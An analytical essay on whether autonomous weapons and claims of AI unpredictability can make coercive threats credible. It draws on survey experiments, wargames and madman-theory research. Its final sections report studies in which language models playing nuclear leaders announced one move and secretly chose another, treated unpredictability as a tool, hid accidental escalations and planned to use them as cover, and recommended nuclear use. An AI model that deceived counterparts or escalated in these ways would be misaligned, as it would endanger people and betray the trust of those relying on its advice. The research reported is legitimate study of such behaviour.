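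A's leaders might also replace the drones' software with a learned system that has never been through a crisis. Its peacetime record would be limited evidence of how it would act in one. Suppose 300 harmless ships have passed the drones and none has been attacked. A system that wrongly attacks one harmless ship in a hundred would still have about a 5 per cent chance of attacking none of the 300. If twenty harmless ships then passed during a crisis, that system would have about an 18 per cent chance of attacking at least one. Ships may also behave quite differently in a crisis than in peacetime.

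Simulated crises can fill some of the gap, but they need to include an adversary that complies. If A trains and tests the drones on thousands of imaginary landings and only a few retreats, it may know the hit rate well but have little idea of the false-alarm rate. In the interview, Horowitz defends simulated data up to a point, since the people who watch for nuclear attacks have never seen one either and also learn from simulations. Horowitz would ask what did the job before and how well. That comparison is a sensible way for A to decide whether to replace its officers, but B can't learn from it whether turning back will make B safer, which determines whether the new drones can coerce B through shared risk.

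The fourth weapon has already killed people. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, describes an attack on Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Russian operators had programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once close, the drone selected its exact target, most likely the propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise and strike. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

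People decided to attack the petrol station, and the drone's software made the final choice of target there. The attack did not depend on whether Ukraine met a condition or the people at the station crossed a line, so neither could have prevented it by complying. Russia's wider bombing may be meant to force concessions from Ukraine, which would make it an attempt at compellence. But any such pressure depends on whether Russia's leaders will keep launching drones, and stop if they get what they want. Letting software choose between a pump and a propane tank doesn't commit them to continuing or to stopping.

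The wreckage also revealed much of what B would want to know about A's drones, namely whether anybody could call them back and what they would attack. Kramer reports that Ukrainian commanders suspected the drones were autonomous partly because they had no antennas. The drone's computer was not encrypted, so investigators could see what kinds of target it searched for.

So captured hardware can partly solve the problem of the steering wheel that the other driver can't see. A missing antenna is better evidence than an announcement, because a drone without an antenna can't receive a radio order to stop. B would still have to find out whether A built its other drones the same way, and whether A had changed their software since. And even a drone that nobody can recall doesn't commit A to anything until a person or machine launches it.

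### Commitment or unwanted danger

Scholars disagree about whether autonomy could make a government's threat believable or would only expose the government and others to accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation can commit a government to its threat, because a computer will carry it out even when doing so would be irrational or enormously damaging, unless somebody has programmed it to take this into account. They compare automation to giving junior commanders the authority to launch, since both move the decision away from the leader whom the adversary expects to back down. They do not recommend automation for this purpose, and they consider automated nuclear launch systems extremely dangerous.

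Horowitz and colleagues had earlier described two ways automation might deter. A state could tie its hands, for example by announcing that any attack on its homeland defences would trigger nuclear escalation. Or it could use automation to make everyone, including itself, less sure what would trigger a launch. They think this uncertainty might appeal to a state that tolerates risk and faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, because the enemy might then limit its attacks. But if such a state ties its hands and can't prove it, they expect it to lose flexibility and make the crisis less stable without strengthening deterrence.

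Horowitz's 2019 work, *When Speed Kills*, focuses on what makes autonomous weapons different. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* lists two characteristics, faster operations and less human control over battlefield decisions. Less human control could make it easier to commit to a threat, since a leader has fewer chances to back down. Higher speed mostly makes accidents harder to stop. A government that buys autonomous weapons to win battles may therefore get both effects without intending to.

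Altmann and Sauer see the loss of control almost entirely as a danger. They argue that people have acted as a fail-safe during past false alarms, and that competition for speed would remove that safeguard. They also expect cheap swarms, which are hard to defend against, to increase the temptation to attack first. They favour a treaty banning autonomous weapons that make life-and-death decisions without human control. Schwartz and Horowitz place the scholar James Johnson among those who similarly fear that machines will escalate a conflict before people can step in. If they are right, A can use this danger as a threat only if B can reduce it by showing restraint.

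Sacks thinks autonomous weapons can contribute to deterrence, and prefers predictable ones. Testing them openly would show an adversary what triggers them and how they respond. But it would also show the adversary how to defeat them, which gives armed forces a reason to keep the best evidence secret. This problem is greater for denial than for a threat of ruin. B can use what it learns about A's beach drones to plan a better landing, but knowing how a doomsday machine works wouldn't help B survive it.

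By 2026 Horowitz was more doubtful that governments would want to commit themselves in this way, because armed forces and political leaders both want to keep control of their most destructive weapons. Governments are likely to be most tempted to automate if they fear they couldn't retaliate after a first strike. Horowitz names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as states that might feel this temptation more strongly.

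These are predictions, and Horowitz says it is too early for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. But B can still use them to judge whether A has automated its missile launches. If A has plenty of missiles hidden in submarines, it has little need to automate their launch, and B should ask for strong evidence before believing that it has. If A has only a few missiles in silos that B can find, automation is more plausible. A may then have automated them out of fear of a first strike, and if so, the trigger is more likely to be an attack on the silos than a landing on the island.

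## What tests on people show about automated threats

A's automated threat works only if B's leaders react as A hopes. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested reactions to such threats in three survey experiments in Britain, two on the public and one on Members of Parliament (MPs). They registered their predictions before collecting the data, so they could not pick a hypothesis afterwards to suit the results.

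### A Russian invasion of Estonia

The surveys described a crisis in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine, in which Vladimir Putin is still in power and Russia has just invaded Estonia. Britain has a duty to help defend Estonia as a fellow NATO member, and it leads the NATO force stationed there. The main question was whether Britain should join its allies in using missiles or strike aircraft against the Russians.

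People read up to three versions of Putin's threat. The mildest appears in full only in the 2025 draft of the paper, where Schwartz and Horowitz call it ambiguous. In this version, Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft and says Russian radar and satellites could detect their use. He doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

In the explicit version, Putin says Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order. Schwartz and Horowitz limited the threat to "at least one" weapon because people might not believe a threat of all-out nuclear war, whoever made the decision.

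The automated version adds an announcement that Russia's artificial intelligence will launch the weapon by itself if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

Schwartz and Horowitz admit that whether Putin's threat is deterrence or compellence is partly a matter of opinion. He wants to prevent a NATO attack, but he also wants NATO to abandon a promise it has already made.

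### What the public thought

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 British citizens. All read the ambiguous threat and then one of the two explicit threats, half the one under Putin's control and half the automated one. After the ambiguous threat, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 per cent did. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People also became less willing to help Estonia by military means that Putin had not ruled out.

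The explicit wording may not account for all of this change. The explicit versions also mentioned the intelligence agencies. Everyone also read the ambiguous threat first, so people could probably tell that the next one was meant to be more alarming. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that such guesses have little effect on people's answers.

The comparison between Putin and the computer is cleaner because different people read each version. Automation raised the perceived probability of nuclear use by an average of 12.3 percentage points. It also nearly doubled the share of people strongly opposed to crossing the line, from 10.9 to 20 per cent. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, which Schwartz and Horowitz attribute to Britain's promise to Estonia and some people's belief that Russia was bluffing.

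The wording of this first study favoured a large effect. One group read that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision," while the other read that Putin would make it, which may have reminded that group that he could still change his mind. Schwartz and Horowitz removed both sentences for the second study, in February 2024, partly because a real system might well include an override.

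The roughly 1,060 people in the second study also found the automated threat more believable. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz put the effect on the public at over 13 points, which is probably the second study's result because they describe a sample of more than 1,000. People who read the automated threat were again less willing to cross the line, but this time the difference was not statistically significant. So the evidence that automation makes the public believe a threat is stronger than the evidence that it makes the public give in to one.

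Even the revised wording doesn't isolate the effect of losing human control. The automated version still included an extra public announcement and an extra fact confirmed by spies. Some people may have found it more believable just because Putin seemed to have prepared more thoroughly.

Both studies also asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. In the first study, automation raised the average estimate by more than 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear might help Russia, since a worried target may be more inclined to back down. But automation raised people's estimates of the risk of nuclear use by almost the same amount whether or not NATO crossed the line, so by those estimates it did not make backing down any safer relative to defying Putin.

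Threatening nuclear war also has drawbacks for the country that does it. Compared with the ambiguous threat, the explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, want more defence spending and favour nuclear disarmament less. Automating the threat made no significant further difference, perhaps because attitudes were already close to their limit. A government that had already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat might therefore provoke little extra hostility by automating it.

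### What MPs thought

The third study, in October 2024, used a YouGov panel of 117 MPs. The sample's party make-up was close to that of the House of Commons, with Labour MPs making up 67 per cent of the sample and 61 per cent of the House. The study kept the milder wording of the second study. Because the sample was so small, each MP read all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order.

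| Average answer | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses one by mistake if NATO doesn't cross | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs found the automated threat no more believable than the one under Putin's control. The survey detected a rise of about four points between the ambiguous threat and Putin's explicit one, so it would very probably have detected an effect as large as the one found among the public. MPs also did not think automation made accidents significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz wonder whether politicians have more faith than the public in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system.

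Still, MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer controlled the launch, a net change of about ten MPs. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in fifty. That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison, but the study made several, which raises the odds that at least one would show a gap like this by chance.

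The size of automation's effect also depends on the measure. On the seven-point scale, making the threat explicit raised opposition by about 0.4, and automating it added about 0.2. But the share of MPs who supported crossing the line was 13.3 percentage points lower under the automated threat than under the ambiguous one, and automation accounts for about nine of those points. Quite a few MPs were probably undecided, so a small push was enough to move them out of the group supporting intervention.

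The MPs had read that the system was on and would launch automatically, which is about as close as a survey can come to Schelling's fixed rule. Although Russia presented the threat as certain, the MPs on average put the chance that Russia would fire at only 39 per cent. They may have doubted the sensors, suspected a hidden override, or not believed the intelligence agencies.

### Why back down from a threat that is no more believable?

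Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because the technology is unfamiliar and nobody can reason or bargain with a computer as they might with Putin. An MP could give 39 per cent as a best guess in both cases but feel much less confident about it when the computer was in charge.

On this account, the automated threat worked partly by creating a shared risk. Russia had promised certain retaliation, but MPs backed away because they couldn't tell what the machine would do.

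However, this kind of uncertainty makes no difference in the arithmetic used earlier for the island. Suppose one MP is confident that the chance of a nuclear strike is 39 per cent, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 9 or 69 per cent. Both face the same average risk, so if they care equally about Estonia and about nuclear war, they should make the same choice. The explanation works only if people dislike unknown odds as such. Many people do, as Daniel Ellsberg famously pointed out.

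Schwartz and Horowitz compare the MPs' reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. An MP might likewise accept the limited loss of Estonia to avoid any chance of nuclear catastrophe. But a 38.5 per cent chance that Putin would order a strike is also a chance of catastrophe, so an MP who reasoned like Pascal would have backed down even without an automated threat.

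The MPs' averages don't suggest that automation made defiance a worse choice, either. Under the formula used for the drones, backing down is better with Putin in control if a nuclear strike is more than about 5 times as bad as a successful intervention is good. With the computer in control, the threshold is about 5.6 times. The difference is too small to mean much, but a more effective threat should have lowered the threshold.

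The survey may also have missed part of what worried MPs. MPs estimated the chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon. An MP who expected a computer to launch more weapons than Putin would, or to be harder to stop after the first launch, could give the same estimate and still be more afraid.

The other explanation is that the machine mainly gives politicians an excuse to back down. An MP who votes to abandon Estonia has to defend that vote, and it may be easier to blame an unprecedented machine than yet another threat from Putin. This would explain why the survey found that willingness to back down rose while beliefs about the danger stayed the same.

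The public's answers are some evidence against this as a full explanation. Members of the public don't face voters and so need no excuse, yet in the first study automation also made them more opposed to crossing the line. According to the 2025 draft, the threat's greater credibility explained only a little over a quarter of that change. Something else was affecting them, plausibly unease about an unpredictable machine. But the second study didn't clearly reproduce the change, and estimates of how much credibility explains are fragile because the researchers randomly assigned the threats, not people's beliefs about them.

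The uncertainty explanation therefore has a slight advantage, since it could apply to both groups. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test either explanation directly. A later survey could ask MPs for the lowest and highest chance of a nuclear strike they consider plausible, to see whether automation widens the range. It could also tell half of them that their decision would remain secret. If automation then made no difference to that half's answers, the political explanation would be much more plausible.

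### What the surveys leave out

In the scenario, intelligence agencies establish whether the system is on. In a real crisis, MPs would have to consider whether Putin was bluffing, and the effect of automation might shrink or disappear. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim can make a target hesitate even if the target doesn't fully believe it. That is plausible, but they chose to test the threats in a strong form and left the effect of doubt about the system for later research.

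People read in every automated threat that the AI would launch if NATO did a particular thing, and none of the threats described the AI as unpredictable. If MPs did back down because they thought it was unpredictable, that was their own assumption. The experiments didn't test how people would react if Putin said that even he didn't know what his AI would do.

The crisis was also hypothetical, and each MP answered alone. A real British government would have advisers, allies and a private line to Moscow. A few weeks after the survey, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russian nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. Schwartz and Horowitz think their results cast doubt on such assurances, but a leader who gives one publicly then has a reason to stand firm that no MP in the survey had. They suggest that target states could use such statements to weaken a nuclear threat,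 but acknowledge that this might lead to escalation.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe changes of 9 to 13 points as "meaningful but modest." A change of that size could matter in a close parliamentary vote, but it gives a government much less reason to expect that automating its missiles would make a determined opponent retreat.

### RAND's wargame

Players in a wargame can respond to each other, unlike people answering a survey. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game about a conventional war in East Asia. In its scenario, China is the dominant power in the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance it, and all four have autonomous weapons.

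The players signalled resolve by changing how autonomous their weapons were. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, gives an example in its account of the game. During a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands, the American and Japanese side set its warships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

This is hard to interpret, because China may have missed the signal, or it may have understood it and decided not to attack the ships. China then put pressure on Japan elsewhere with a blockade. Missile defences also work by denial, so switching them to autonomous mode didn't commit anyone to a wider war.

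The blockade led to the first serious misunderstanding. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to close one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine.

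Those were the first deaths in the game. In *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a RAND interview, Wong recalls that they "really raised the temperature" and that the game was different afterwards. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew out of range with damage and casualties. China declared victory, and the Americans said they would have considered attacking its aircraft carriers if play had continued.

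The deaths help explain why RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Russia reacted in a similar way in 2015. It took no visible action in October, when Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into Turkish airspace. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed rebels whom Turkey supported. But RAND also found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not make a commitment to an ally look weaker, so it is unclear what these findings imply for A's drones.

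In RAND's analysis, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation reports it, the risk of escalation depends on who makes the decisions and who is exposed to attack. Escalation is least likely when people decide and machines do most of the fighting, as was mainly the case for the United States and Japan. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, as was mainly the case for China. But the more cautious arrangement left the allies reacting to China's moves, which a government might see as a reason to accept more automation despite the danger.

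The game shows how machines could make a crisis harder to control, but it offers little evidence that this danger would work as a threat. The allied fleets withdrew after a missile attack, not out of fear of what China's AI might do next. This was also only one game, and other players might have chosen differently. Unlike the surveys, it had no comparison group playing the same crisis without autonomous weapons.

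Other wargames suggest that a target may try to disable an automated system instead of giving in to the threat. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had officers, officials and academics play through a nuclear crisis. Many of those who could hack the enemy's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability went on to launch a nuclear attack. The British surveys didn't offer hacking as an option, so they can't show how many MPs would have preferred it to backing down or fighting.

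These findings also differ greatly from what happens when a machine is the target of the threat. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders on both sides of simulated nuclear crises. When one model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, and more often escalated in return. These actions included nuclear use as well as threats, so the figure isn't comparable with the nine-point change among MPs. But if B's leaders rely on such models for advice in a crisis, A can't assume that a threat that frightens people will lead the models to advise backing down.

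## Judging a claim that one's own AI is unpredictable

Suppose A's president announces on television that new software now controls the island's drones. The president says that nobody, including the engineers who wrote it, can predict what it will do if B's ships come close, so B would be wise to stay away. A has not promised to retaliate, so B can't catch A breaking a promise. B has to work out whether the danger exists and whether staying away would reduce it.

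Schelling offers two tests for a claim like this. The simpler one is whether a government has done anything to raise the risk of war, because it can't raise the risk just by saying so. He imagines a government warning its enemy that it was about 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday but is 7 per cent ready today. The warning doesn't raise the risk unless the government also acts in a way that leaves everybody, itself included, less sure that it can keep the conflict under control.

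The other test concerns the popular advice to keep an enemy guessing. Schelling thinks this can make sense, but not if the enemy is only "guessing about our own motivation." A has to entangle its forces with B's so thoroughly that even A isn't sure it could avoid a fight.

B can apply these tests to the president's announcement by asking whether A has done anything besides talk, whether A can still switch the software off, and whether B would be safer if it complied.

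A can easily claim that its software is unpredictable, so B should look for steps that A would find risky if the claim were true, such as replacing tested software with untested software. If A can turn the drones off at any moment, they stay dangerous only while A chooses to leave them on, so B is again partly guessing about A's willingness to keep taking the risk. Complying helps B only if the software is much less likely to attack ships that stay away than ships that come close, which is the false-alarm test again.

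| What A does | Anything besides talk? | Who can end the danger? | Is B safer if it withdraws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president says nobody can predict the drones | No | A, as far as B knows | B can't tell |
| A installs untested software but keeps its radio link to the drones | Yes | A or B | Probably, if the drones stay in the zone |
| A also removes the link, and programs the drones to land once B's ships are 20 miles away | Yes | B | Yes, if the program works |
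| A lets the same software fly armed aircraft along B's coast | Yes | Perhaps nobody | No |

The third row comes closest to Schelling's roulette box, but it depends on the drones landing when they should, which is hard to rely on when nobody can predict their software. The box is random only in when it goes off. B knows the odds and what will stop the wheel, and can rely on it to stop. A government that wanted to create a risk on purpose would do better to fit well-tested drones with a simple random device and publish the odds.

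### Why the claim might work

B may worry about the claim without fully believing it. Schwartz and Horowitz make this argument about automated nuclear threats, and it applies at least as well to a claim of unpredictability. Suppose again that an added risk of ruin of just over 1 percentage point is enough to deter B. If B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the president is telling the truth, and that landing would in that case add 5 percentage points to the risk of ruin, the added risk is 1.5 points, so B should stay at home.

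A more extreme claim might deter B less. If the president said that A's missiles would certainly launch by themselves after a landing, B might see only one chance in 200 that this was true, and so a launch risk of only 0.5 per cent. B would have to believe that the missiles were connected, that the sensors worked and that nobody could intervene, whereas ordinary experience is enough to convince B that software sometimes goes wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the flight-control software of Boeing's 737 MAX, which caused fatal airline crashes in 2018 and 2019. B's leaders may also have seen headlines such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

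In a 2019 essay, also called *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London described a machine that might have this effect. It could escalate a conflict by itself, and its owner could not intervene after turning it on. Since nobody can see how such a system reaches its decisions, an enemy would have to think hard before provoking it, and Payne thought this might be "a force for stability." The British MPs who became more willing to back down from a computer, though they thought it no more likely than Putin to launch, may have been reacting to the same uncertainty.

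But Payne objected that the fear is useful only if the enemy hasn't turned on a machine of its own. Two such machines wouldn't intimidate each other, and it isn't clear when either would accept defeat.

### Why the claim might fail or backfire

A government with perfectly reliable drones can also claim that they are unpredictable, with little risk of exposure. If A says its drones will certainly attack and they don't, B has caught A in a lie. But anything the drones do is consistent with a claim that nobody knows what they will do. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that leaders who publicly say they have automated a launch put their reputations at stake, which may make them easier to believe. A president who only claims unpredictability has much less reputation at stake.

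The speech might even reassure B. Schelling observes that governments have strong public-relations reasons not to admit they could make disastrous errors. Suppose B starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that A's software is out of control, and that a government with such software would admit it one time in ten, while a government with reliable software would falsely claim to have lost control three times in ten. After hearing the president, B should lower its suspicion to a little under 4 per cent.

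A also has no good way to prove that its AI is unpredictable. Even if A shared its source code, the code of a learned system might not settle the question. A could invite B's engineers to watch the drones behave erratically in tests, but B would then learn which situations cause the erratic behavior.

That would weaken the defence of the beach, because unpredictable drones may also fail to attack. A would be giving up some deterrence by denial for a doubtful threat of escalation. When the drones defeated 80 per cent of landings, losses of slightly more than a quarter of the island's value were enough to deter B. If the speech persuades B that they would defeat only 60 per cent, the losses would have to exceed two-thirds of that value.

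A's own side would also hear the claim. Naval officers would have to sail near these drones, and allies might wonder whether a software fault could draw them into a war. Kahn's warning about allies applies here, since they won't want to live with the threat if they believe it, but won't rely on it otherwise.

The worst outcome for A is that B believes the president and attacks. Schelling explains the danger with the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot first because he fears that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to.

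Schelling tried to calculate how such fears add up. He started with the chance that the other side really wants to attack, then took the chance that it thinks you want to attack, then the chance that it thinks you think it wants to, and so on. If each of the first three chances is 5 per cent and any one of them is enough to cause an attack, the total is about 14 per cent. He wasn't satisfied with this method, because every number needs a separate guess. But it shows why the president's speech is risky. The speech gives B reason to fear both that the drones will attack unprovoked and that they will mistake B's precautions for an attack.

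### What governments say instead

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have publicly said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Schwartz and Horowitz write that the United States and China have informally agreed not to automate nuclear decisions.

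These statements are also easy to make insincerely. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls human control of nuclear launches necessary but not enough, because governments have agreed on no definitions, rules or means of holding one another to account. Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding agreement, although they think it might be impossible to verify. They argue that a formal promise would at least give governments more to lose by cheating.

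The promises would also still allow A to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons while putting unpredictable software in its beach drones. But if a government promises its allies human control and then tells B that no one can control its software, B can read both statements and has reason to doubt at least one of them. Schelling thought governments would not mention the chance that they might lose control, even when it was an important part of their influence.

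### Leaders who seemed mad

The closest evidence from human behaviour is research on leaders who seemed irrational or pretended to be. The madman theory holds that such a leader has an advantage in a crisis, because an adversary can't dismiss a ruinous threat on the grounds that a sensible person would not carry it out. Daniel Ellsberg lectured on "The Political Uses of Madness" in Boston in March 1959, and President Nixon later tried the tactic. According to a commentary on the Tufts University website, neither Ellsberg nor Schelling ever recommended the tactic to a president or expected it to work well for long. By several accounts, Nixon's attempts won no concessions.

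McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, ran the first large statistical test. She used news reports to measure how mad other people thought each leader was, then examined how often leaders with such reputations became targets and how often their own targets resisted. In a correction, McManus (2020) fixed an error in the data on military power and published new results.

The corrected results suggest that a reputation for madness weakens deterrence. They cover 62,384 observations, each pairing one leader with another in a given year. Leaders with a slight reputation for madness were about 1.4 times as likely as others to become the target of a military threat or attack. The estimated effect of a strong reputation was much larger.

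The results for bargaining are more mixed. In 42 per cent of the 759 disputes covered, the target responded with military moves of its own. Targets were more likely to do so when the challenger had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation seemed to help the challenger, but only when the challenger's country had less than about 40 per cent of the two states' combined military power.

B should treat these numbers with caution. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes involved a challenger with a strong reputation, and the effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years. The deterrence result draws on many more cases, but Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influenced it most. Newspapers may also call a leader mad because the leader has done something alarming, and other states may attack because of that act rather than the reputation. McManus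 allows for this partly by controlling for how many disputes each leader had recently started.

McManus's explanation is that a leader who seems mad can't make a believable promise of peace, so an adversary gains little safety by giving in. According to the abstract for a CEIBS talk on this research, *Crazy Like a Fox?*, seeming mad makes threats more believable and promises less so, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong.

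Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge reached a similar conclusion from historical cases in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020). They argue that targets often miss the message or don't believe it. Those who do believe it may still refuse to give in, because they can't trust the madman's assurances.

Joshua Schwartz ran five survey experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) and found that perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages against foreign adversaries but did significant harm to the leader at home, which could cancel some of the benefit. Schwartz, who later tested automated threats with Horowitz, considers this clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research had found. Survey respondents don't have to deal with the leader for years, though, so an experiment may miss some of the distrust that builds up over time.

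The kind of madness also seems to matter. The Tufts commentary describes work by McManus suggesting that the tactic works better for leaders with extreme goals than for those with extreme methods, and better for leaders who seem mad about one issue than for those who seem mad in general. By analogy, A would do better to say that its software will defend the beach despite almost any losses than to say that nobody knows what the software will do.

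Owning an unpredictable AI does not easily solve the problem of promises. If A's government is sensible, B could fear the machine and still trust the government to keep a bargain. But the government can promise to stop the machine only if it has an off switch, and B may then wait for the government to use it. A could avoid this by making B's withdrawal the only thing that stops the machine, as in the third row of the table. A would then have to persuade B that the machine is unpredictable but would reliably detect when B complied.

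### The model that called its unpredictability an asset

*AI Arms and Influence*, Payne's study of February 2026, describes war games in which three language models could use the madman strategy of appearing irrational. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in all, as the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. The 30 available moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, both sides announced an intended move and then secretly chose a real one, which could be different.

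Gemini wrote in one game, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." It treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns, compared with 14 per cent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2.

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponents rated its recent signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
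| Opponents rated its recent signals not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Wins against the other models, out of 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Gemini was hard to predict, its opponents distrusted it, and it won least often. That fits the research on human madmen, but it is weak evidence that unpredictability made Gemini lose. Gemini won four of its twelve games, and a player with an even chance in each game would do that badly or worse about one time in five. Gemini was also the worst forecaster. On a scale where all-out nuclear war scored 1,000, its predictions of the opponent's next move were off by an average of 149 points, compared with 85 for Claude and 97 for GPT-5.2. In two games it dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs just before a nuclear attack.

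Gemini may also have taken the idea from Payne's instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and given to bravado. Some of Gemini's remarks repeat that description closely. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also played that leader and never treated unpredictability as a strategy.

GPT-5.2 benefited from a different kind of unpredictability. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. With a deadline approaching, it became far more aggressive and won six games out of eight. In one of these it held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign its opponent hadn't expected. But a surprise attack works because the victim has no warning, whereas A's president is giving a warning and hopes never to attack.

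### Accidents, threats and trust in the games

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model made a nuclear-level move, even if it was only a signal, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps more aggressive. Only the side that had the accident was told about it.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models could have told their opponents that a move was unintended, and the instructions prompted them to consider doing so, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that Claude's signals were unreliable and attributed this to Claude's aggressive tendencies. Leaders make the same mistake, according to the work by Jervis that Rovner cites.

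Some models tried to take advantage of their accidents. When Gemini played against itself, it reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to use that impression to secure its gains. Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for a later deliberate move. B should expect A to be tempted to do the same. Once the president has said that nobody can predict the drones, A can order an attack and blame the software.

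We can learn little from the number of accidents, because the rules largely determined it. If each nuclear-level move has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, a side that makes ten such moves has a 65 per cent chance of at least one. The rules also produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower move, and an accident raised it to the top of the scale. One of those choices was already the second-highest move, so any accident would have meant all-out war. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, singles out this part of the design for closer scrutiny. Accidents in the game could only make matters worse, whereas a real malfunction might stop a missile from leaving its silo.

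Threats usually failed too. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that," and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. But GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, so the figure mostly reflects how opponents treated one model that they had learned to discount. Claude made only 34 threats, with about the same success rate, 29 per cent.

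The scoring also discouraged backing down. Each turn, the side that had made the more aggressive move gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight moves that involved a concession. The most serious nuclear threats earned full credit only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Payne found that threats worked mainly for a side that had already shown it would act, but the rules themselves made threats without action weak.

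Payne also concludes, from the three games in which a model played itself, that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict.

| Game | Credibility of the two sides | First nuclear-level move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Two copies of Claude believed each other and escalated fast. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also believed each other, but neither went beyond nuclear signalling in a game that lasted the full 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini didn't believe each other and reached the nuclear level soonest. So credibility doesn't guarantee peace, but three games are too few to show that it speeds up conflict. What each side credibly intended to do probably mattered more than credibility itself.

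### Newer models, and what they can show

Payne expected newer versions to replace these models soon, and they have. Researchers have since tested other models, but in different exercises, so the results don't show whether a newer Gemini would still use the madman strategy.

Jensen and colleagues put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model (58 per cent of answers), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent). In Payne's games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon 95 per cent of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with Jensen's, because a long contest against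 an opponent gives a model many more chances to escalate than a single request for advice.

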